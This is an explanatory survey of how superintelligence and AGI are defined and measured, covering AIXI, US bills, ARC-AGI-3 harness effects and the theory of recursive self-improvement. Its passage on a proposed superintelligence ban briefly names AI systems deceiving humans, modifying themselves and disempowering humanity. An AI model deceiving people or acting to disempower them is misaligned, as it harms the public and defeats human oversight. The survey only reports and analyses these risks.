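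No computer can run AIXI, because weighing its hypotheses requires knowing what infinitely many programs eventually output. Some of those programs run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure can identify all of them. For the same reason, nobody can exactly calculate K or the program lengths in Chollet's measure. Researchers have written approximations of AIXI that improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of it to improve steadily. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a huge network to predict text roughly approximates the predictive part of AIXI, though they call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive.

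AIXI also cannot represent a world that it is part of, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. It therefore reasons as if it were outside the world. For the same reason, it cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with others like them.

Critics object to averaging over so many environments, because people want AI that is useful in this world and most of the environments in the sum look nothing like it. An engineer could improve a system's score with skills that nobody will ever need. Genewein and colleagues reply that anyone who narrows the set of environments has to make strong assumptions about which ones matter. They mention restricting it to tasks of present and future human interest, which would sacrifice many of AIXI's guarantees. The objection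 would be serious if somebody used the measure to rank products, but Genewein and colleagues use it only to support the idea of a continuous scale with plenty of room above the human level. The odd environments do less harm to that argument.

A second objection, harder to answer, is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. If another language made the right game 3 bits long and the left game 5, the last two agents in the table would swap scores. The usual reply is that any language can imitate any other through an interpreter of fixed length, so program lengths change by no more than a constant. But the weights depend exponentially on program length, so a 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of 2^100. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of language makes the score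 subjective, and that an unlucky choice makes AIXI behave very badly. The formal top of the scale is therefore defined only after somebody has picked a language, and the mathematics does not determine which one to pick.

### What no superintelligence could do

A system far above human level would still not be all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues list several kinds of limit.

Physics sets some of the limits on a superintelligence. No signal travels faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space can hold only a finite amount of information. Rearranging matter also takes a lot of time and resources, and some logically possible arrangements cannot exist with finite energy.

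If a process is too complicated to simulate accurately, the only way to learn the result is to wait for it. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after ten years takes ten years, however clever the people or machines running it. The definition requires a superintelligence to work about ten times as fast as the experts, and only the word "virtually" allows for exceptions like this.

A superintelligence would also be limited by missing information, since measurements have finite precision. In a system like the weather, tiny errors grow until they make the forecast useless, and better reasoning cannot recover information that was never measured.

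The other limits come from the theory of computation. For some problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, every known method that always succeeds needs an impractical number of steps in the worst case. Good approximate routes are often easy to find, however, which makes this limit less restrictive in practice. Undecidability is a stricter limit, because no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. A superintelligence could answer this question for many programs, including some for which people cannot, but not for all of them.

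Genewein and colleagues admit that such limits are of little help in judging whether the achievements people most want to know about, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain, are possible. The list is a good answer to anyone who thinks a superintelligence could do anything, but it leaves open nearly everything between present technology and those limits.

### Companies and the White House

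In 2025, Meta wrote about "personal" superintelligence and Microsoft about "humanist" superintelligence. These adjectives concern who benefits from a system and who controls it, whereas the researchers' definitions concern how capable it is. In July, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". He described how it would help people, for example to reach their own goals, but did not define it. In November, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He used the term for very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to specialize in particular domains, with medicine as a leading example. A system that is superhuman only at medicine is not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition or DeepMind's.

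In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A week later he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

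Trump's order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That law, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so a program that recommends films qualifies. The order justifies the new name by the abilities of today's most advanced systems, but its definition sets no minimum ability.

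The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition that reflects those abilities. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that only Congress can change the statutory definition and that the order imposes no duties on private parties. A new definition could matter more than the name, because it could change which products fall under laws that refer to artificial intelligence. According to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Trump wrote in late November that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the name mandatory.

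On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* and Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* describe its provisions in detail, but neither reports a definition of the term. The accord does not need one, because its commitments concern companies that develop frontier models, whether or not anyone considers those models superintelligent. The term is also only a name in the "Super Intelligence Force", a group of officials whose creation Carter (2026) reported in October in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

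### Bills that define the word

An American bill from 2025 would have the government test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of superintelligence. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods in its definition of superintelligence, which neither Good nor Bostrom required. The requirement makes sense in a law about risk, since a system that stops after every answer is easier to supervise.

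In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes an earlier statement in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others made the same demand. Sanders and Casar's first summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The word "match" brings in AGI, so the ban would have applied to a system that most researchers place well below superintelligence. When the two presented the bill later that month, Common Dreams quoted a narrower wording that requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". Sanders and Casar still did not specify which humans, so the ban might cover a system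 slightly better than the median person at most things, or only one that beats the best people.

Both versions add a separate test of whether a system could disempower humanity. A system could meet this test without being generally intelligent. The test differs from the researchers' definitions, but it refers directly to the danger.

| Text | Does it define the word? | Would an AI at the human median in most fields count? |
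|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Yes, informally | No |
| Zuckerberg's letter | No | Impossible to tell |
| Suleyman's essay | It describes aims and limits | Impossible to tell |
| S. 2938 | Yes | Not unless it can also work alone for long periods |
| Sanders and Casar, first summary | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar, later wording | Yes | No, unless it could disempower or destroy humanity |
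| Trump's executive order | Yes, as a synonym for AI | Yes, and so would a film recommender |
| White House accord | Press accounts report no definition | Impossible to tell |

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to modify their own functions. Read literally, the self-modification criterion covers the coding agents of Zhang and colleagues, which rewrite their own software but are far from superintelligent. Lawmakers may want to stop such work early, but they would need to specify how much self-modification to allow.

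The bill would also impose a temporary pause on advanced AI. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the sponsors set the trigger at more than 10^25 computing operations in training, and that the bill was in committee in both chambers in November. Developers can calculate before training whether a run will exceed that threshold, which they cannot do with a definition based on ability. However, the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a system can do. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, a model trained within the limit could perform as well as one trained with about 240 times as much computation today.

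## Tests of how general current systems are

To turn a definition of AGI into a test, someone has to choose the tasks, the conditions under which a system attempts them, and how to score the results. In the best-known tests of 2025 and 2026, these choices sometimes changed a score as much as a new model did.

### Ten abilities and one total

The psychological profile that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Definition of AGI* gives up to 10 points for each of ten abilities. They divide each ability further. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. There is no fixed exam. They describe the tasks, give examples and let anyone grade a system with the best tests available, so two graders may reach different totals. These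 are their own grades for two OpenAI models:

| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
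| Total | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Both models scored zero on memory storage, which includes tests such as asking for the name of a person the system met yesterday, or for a document in a format agreed earlier in the week. Both also lost all 4 points for accurate recall because they often made things up. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, so a later model could prove new theorems without gaining a point.

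The total is an ordinary average of the ten abilities, which means that good mathematics can make up for a missing memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this, because a person or a machine with one essential part missing usually works badly as a whole. A geometric mean is stricter. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which for GPT-5, with each ability as a percentage, gives:

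(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

The same grades therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or nowhere at all.

The geometric mean is too sensitive to scores at or near zero. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for storing memories, its ordinary total would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 49%. Fourati avoids exact zeros by replacing them with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 16% (the calculation starts from an earlier total of 58%). The result depends heavily on the replacement value. The grades in the table give 39% with a hundredth of full marks and 4% with a millionth of a millionth.

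Fourati's preferred measure averages the results of many kinds of mean, from lenient to strict, and scores GPT-4 at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%. Fourati points out that GPT-5's score is close to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak support for the measure, since percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

Under this definition, the choice of average affects how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not whether it qualifies, because every average gives 100% only when all ten abilities have full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. That seems the best solution, since all the averages are calculated from the profile.

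In August 2026, the web page of Hendrycks and colleagues for the project still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, tries to test learning directly, in keeping with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The foundation believes that developers' training data eventually covered this kind of puzzle, whether by accident or on purpose. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a reasoning record in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, where 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the test.

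In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things and seeing what changes, then plan how to complete the level. The designers left out words, numbers and recognizable pictures, so general knowledge is of little use. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 private and uses 55 of them for its official ranking of models.

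A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level the formula is

(human actions / system's actions)²

with a cap slightly above full marks. The human number is the median among first-time players who completed the level. If they needed 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels with twice as many actions as people gets 25% on each, and its score for the game is 6/15 × 25% = 10%.

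The formula is so strict that very low scores are hard to interpret. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.50% by completing all the introductory levels with nearly four times as many actions as people take, or by completing about one in thirteen of them with as many actions as people take. In both cases, it would fail every other level.

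The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games reflects how it selected them. It tested each game on about ten members of the public and kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI later estimated from the records of play that the average tester would have scored 48% on these games.

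In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user called the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measures to get a striking result. The criticism is partly right, because the 100% reflects what at least a couple of people in a group can do, while a model's score describes one system, and readers of the headline were likely to compare the two. But the gap was real, since even the average tester's 48% was far above 0.50%, although the private games are harder than the public ones. The foundation also published the human results needed to check this.

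### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's private games on the same day in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the difference came from the harness, the software around the model. With the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

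OpenAI had described this effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirmed that the harness matters:

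| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness with reasoning switched off than in the first with maximum reasoning. Oddly, in the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning has to think in its replies, which the harness keeps.

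How much credit a model deserves for a score depends on its harness, because people can build their own strategies into one. With a harness built by researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that harnesses engineered for the test are not a useful measure of progress towards AGI, because they do not carry over reliably to unfamiliar games. The Provider Adapter gives the model a better memory of its own work but no advice on how to play. Astra's 99.9% with the adapter is therefore good evidence of what it can work out in a new game under conditions close to those in OpenAI's products. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies, since the conditions for that score are the same for every model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with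 the harness used.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement. Comparing Astra with the models of March is slightly less fair, because ARC Prize has since changed its prompt. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a record of 1.5%, describes new wording that explicitly invites models to carry information forward.

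With the better harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. Astra cost much more per game than the human testers, however. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

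Astra also devised some of its own methods, including a compact notation for the objects in a game and the moves it planned. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a navigation program, then added one for combat and one that modelled the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. These programs are ordinary algorithms, but Astra had to discover the rules they represented by playing the game. ARC Prize notes that these results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had no such tools.

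### The length of a task

An ARC-AGI-3 game usually takes a person a few minutes, so it does not test whether a system can complete a long piece of work. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are hard for the model. If a set contained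 only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one more success would change the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. A long horizon in software is also little evidence of how well a model does other kinds of work.

### From a record score to AGI

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said in September that AGI had arrived. In OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize Foundation president Greg Kamradt calls Astra the best model the foundation has ever tested, but the foundation did not claim that it was AGI.

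ARC Prize had invited some confusion on this point when it published the human results and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September a model had matched the people in that dataset. But the foundation had said from the beginning that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, also disputed that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

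In November, the business professor Ethan Mollick assessed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as a system that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. Among other things, he asked the model to turn a small keyboard into a game console, which it did at the first attempt without public instructions, and to start a business that would need almost none of his time. For the business, it compared 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His tasks are more varied than ARC Prize's games and closer to real work, but he chose them and judged the results himself.

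Other test results also suggest caution about Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%. In a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Astra scored 29.8% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. These percentages are not directly comparable with ARC-AGI-3 scores, but the robot test shows that a model can be excellent at learning unfamiliar games and still be far behind another model at a different task.

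A test can only show how well a particular system, with particular software, does on particular tasks. To estimate its ability across all cognitive tasks, researchers would need a representative sample of them, but nobody has a complete list to draw from. In practice, they choose tasks they can write, score and run at a reasonable cost.

Low scores need the same caution. The harness kept erasing Sol's reasoning, which was much of the reason its early results made it look almost incapable of learning a new game. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. These tests will be harder to score because their designers cannot list every good answer in advance.

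## Mathematical theory of programs that write better programs

The modern form of Lovelace's objection is that a program cannot produce more than people put into it. When made exact, this is true of information but not of speed or usefulness. If it were true in every sense, no AI could design an AI better than itself.

### Information in and information out

The exact version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length K that Legg and Hutter used to weight their environments. A million zeros have a small K, since a very short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of nearly a million bits. For any program that runs on an input and stops,

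K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(input) + c

One way to describe a program's output is to give the program, its input, and an instruction to run the program on that input, so the shortest description of the output cannot be longer than this one. The constant c is the length of the instruction, which depends on the programming language but not on the program or the input. A 1,000-bit program with a 500-bit input can print a billion symbols, but by this measure they contain at most about 1,500 bits of information, plus the constant.

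Suppose a program tries candidate algorithms in a fixed order and stops at the first one that passes a test. The search program and the test together determine which algorithm it finds, much as axioms determine which theorems can be proved. By the same bound, that algorithm contains no more information than the search program and the test together.

But K does not measure how long a program runs. A program can sort 20 numbers by trying every possible order until it finds the ascending one. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so at a billion per second this could take up to 77 years. Another program can repeatedly compare neighbours and swap any that are out of order, which takes at most 190 comparisons. Both programs are a few lines long. A system that was given the first and wrote the second would add almost no information, but it would replace an impractical method with a practical one.

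*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games using only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so the bound implies that the trained network contains little information (apart from any random numbers used in training), yet it plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues propose another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity even when it cannot increase K. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical about self-improving language models, but also accepts that computation can make more of a fixed amount of information accessible.

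Most AI systems are not closed. A program that flips coins can exceed the bound, because fewer than one random sequence in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. As *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains, internal randomness can help a system explore, but it adds no information about the outside world unless something connects the two. Data and evaluators can provide that connection. For instance, when an evaluator times a candidate program on a real processor, the result contains information about the processor that may not be in the search program or its instructions.

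### Levin's universal search

If a better program exists and a test can recognize it, a computer can eventually find it by searching. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method that is, in one sense, the best possible. It works for any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Marcus Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* starts with two methods, A and B, when nobody knows which is faster. A computer can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes, which takes at most twice as long as the faster one alone. Levin search extends this to all possible programs. They cannot have equal shares of the time, because there are infinitely many of them, so a program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l). *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, also by Hutter, describes a version for an ordinary computer, which works in phases numbered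 i = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. In phase i, take every program shorter than i bits.
2. Run each program of length l for 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets two.
3. Check whatever the programs output, and stop if one of the outputs solves the problem.
4. Otherwise start phase i + 1, in which every program gets twice as many steps as before and slightly longer programs join in.

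If some program of l bits finds a solution and checks it in time t, Levin search takes about 2^l × t. When t is one second, that is about 12 days for a 20-bit program and 35,000 years for a 40-bit program. Forty bits hold only five characters of ordinary text. If each of the 17 instructions in AlphaDev's sorting program took three bytes, the program would be 408 bits long, and Levin search would need more than 10^100 seconds to find it, even if the program ran in a billionth of a second.

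Levin search is still optimal in the mathematical sense, because the factor 2^l stays the same however large the problem gets. Hutter found another method that works for any well-defined problem and eventually comes within a factor of five of the fastest algorithm whose speed can be proved, but its fixed startup time is an even larger constant. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin points out that this concept of optimality ignores constant factors, and concludes that people must have some efficient and fairly universal guessing methods built in.

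In *The New AI*, Jürgen Schmidhuber describes Levin search with any starting bias P in place of the rule based on length. The search then takes about t/P, where P is the probability that the bias gives to the right program. If a trained network gives our 40-bit program a probability of one in a thousand, the search takes about 17 minutes instead of 35,000 years. If the network gives it a probability of zero, the search never finds it. Because a good bias shortens the search so much, AlphaDev used a neural network to guide its search, and later systems have language models write the candidates.

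### The Gödel machine

A search can also improve its guesses by raising the probability of whatever worked last time. Schmidhuber notes that each search is then optimal for its current bias, but the changes to that bias may not be optimal. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the change was worth making.

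The machine starts with one program that deals with the outside world, perhaps by an ordinary learning method, and another that searches for proofs, using a relative of Levin search. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the environment, the resources that computing uses, and the utility function, which defines success. It generates proposed rewrites of the software, each paired with an attempted proof. Every step in a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so the searcher cannot prove a false statement unless the axioms are wrong. When it proves that making a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is, the machine makes the change.

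A machine that leaves its software as it is continues to search for other rewrites. A proof that a rewrite is better than leaving the software alone therefore also shows that it is better than waiting for any other rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber calls such changes globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

The proofs the machine needs may be hard or impossible to find. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to ignore some real improvements. It must also ignore any it cannot prove in the time available. People often adopt changes because they worked in trials, and as far as anyone knows, no major advance in language models came with a proof that it would raise future performance. Schmidhuber's reply that people cannot do much either when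 no proof exists therefore seems wrong as a description of engineering.

Missing axioms are probably a bigger problem than Gödel's theorem. People can write down exactly what counts as correct for a sorting routine, but a proof about a system that answers questions from the public would need axioms about what the public will ask.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The user sets a limit on the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement, and each test uses up part of it. With a limit of 5%, for example, the tests could allow error rates of 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, which never add up to more than 5%. Later tests therefore need stronger evidence, which takes more resources to gather, and the guarantee covers only the measure of success that the user chose. If the system can keep widening the range of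 versions it might turn into, some version will eventually score well by luck. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better validation score is not enough unless this range stays limited relative to the data. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such guarantee and relies on test scores.

### Undecidability and "no free lunch"

People sometimes cite two more results as proof that self-improvement is impossible. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it always returns a sorted list. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies a related argument to the relation between an agent and a proposed change to that agent.

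This rules out an inspector that correctly approves or rejects every rewrite, but an inspector can still be right about many rewrites and reject the rest. The limit also does not apply to sufficiently restricted programs. For example, three numbers can be ordered in only 13 ways, counting ties, so 13 tests settle whether a program without loops that only compares and swaps them sorts correctly. A Gödel machine avoids the problem by considering only rewrites that come with a proof.

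Self-modification has a related limit, because a program that rewrites itself is still a program, and so is the combination of all its versions. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* therefore distinguishes proving that an agent has improved, which may be possible, from proving that it can solve a problem no program with its resources could solve, which is impossible however many times the agent rewrites itself. As far as anyone knows, people cannot solve every undecidable problem either.

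The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, concern averages over all possible problems. Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, so there are eight arrangements. Whatever order a searcher opens the boxes in, it finds a coin at the first attempt in four arrangements, at the second in two and at the third in one, and the remaining arrangement has no coin. If all eight count equally, no order is better than another. The theorems extend this result to every search method that doesn't look in the same place twice.

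So no method can be best without some assumption about the problems. But if coins are usually in the third box, opening it first is better, and a system that learns this has improved. Almost all possible problems have no pattern, just as almost all long strings of coin flips have none, but people don't use computers to solve those problems. The theorems therefore allow one system to be better than another at problems that arise in practice.

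### Good's argument, premise by premise

None of these results settles whether improvements will build on each other. Good thought they would. He wrote that after the first ultraintelligent machine there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", in words that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes in full. His argument has these parts, and he left the last two unstated:

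1. People can build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
4. A machine it designs will itself be a better designer, so the process can repeat.
5. The improvements do not get smaller or slower so quickly that progress fades.

Step 3 follows from 1 and 2, at least if people work alone. But Good's argument requires the machine to design something better than itself, not merely better than what people would have designed. This is plausible, since people designed the first machine and it is a better designer than they are, but it assumes that intelligence still has room to grow. The argument depends most on the fifth step. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even full automation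 of AI research need not lead to an explosion if new ideas become harder to find or something else holds up the process.

### A simple model of the speed

The fifth step is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a time T, and every later doubling takes a fixed fraction f of the time of the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

T + fT + f²T + … = T/(1 − f), if f is below 1

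If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months (T) and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before (f), the doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 60 months. If f is 1, capability doubles every 12 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. If f is greater than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

| f | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
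|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 15 months | 89 months | 33 years |

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which computers take two years to double in speed. The AI researchers running on them then also work twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point speed would become infinite.

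Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability would become infinite at a finite date. He shows that this result depends on the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. Infinitely many rounds would have to fit in before that date, so the generation time must shrink quickly towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, capability stays finite however much each round adds.

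This matters less for safety than it may seem. Suppose each round doubles capability, the first round takes T = 12 months, and each later round takes f = 0.8 times as long as the one before, but never less than one month. Rounds shorten to one month after about 56 months, and capability then doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. Ord similarly expects progress to speed up, settle at a faster exponential rate, and then level off at some ceiling, which could be well below the limits of intelligence.

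Another weakness is that the meaning of "doubling of capability" depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The choice of scale can therefore affect whether f is below 1. Economists mostly avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, meaning how little computing a system needs to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency is easier to measure, but Ord observes that using it models a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

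### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In these models, r, the "returns to research effort", is the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles, if effort grows steadily. Once AI does all the research, research effort rises in proportion to software quality. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judged it plausible that returns to software research were high enough for accelerating growth, but called the evidence inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from past progress in three subfields of AI. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide:

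- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and find that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months because software improvements alone have been doubling training efficiency at that rate. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. (The simple formula gives 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, for all the doublings.) At the low end of the first interval, with the difficulty of finding new ideas unchanged, each doubling would instead take about 21% longer than the last.

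The calculation assumes full automation and no other bottlenecks. In it, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that a training run can now take three months or more. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from bigger computers, because computing power grew very fast in the period they cover. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who published papers in a field, which could bias the results in either direction. On the other hand, most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

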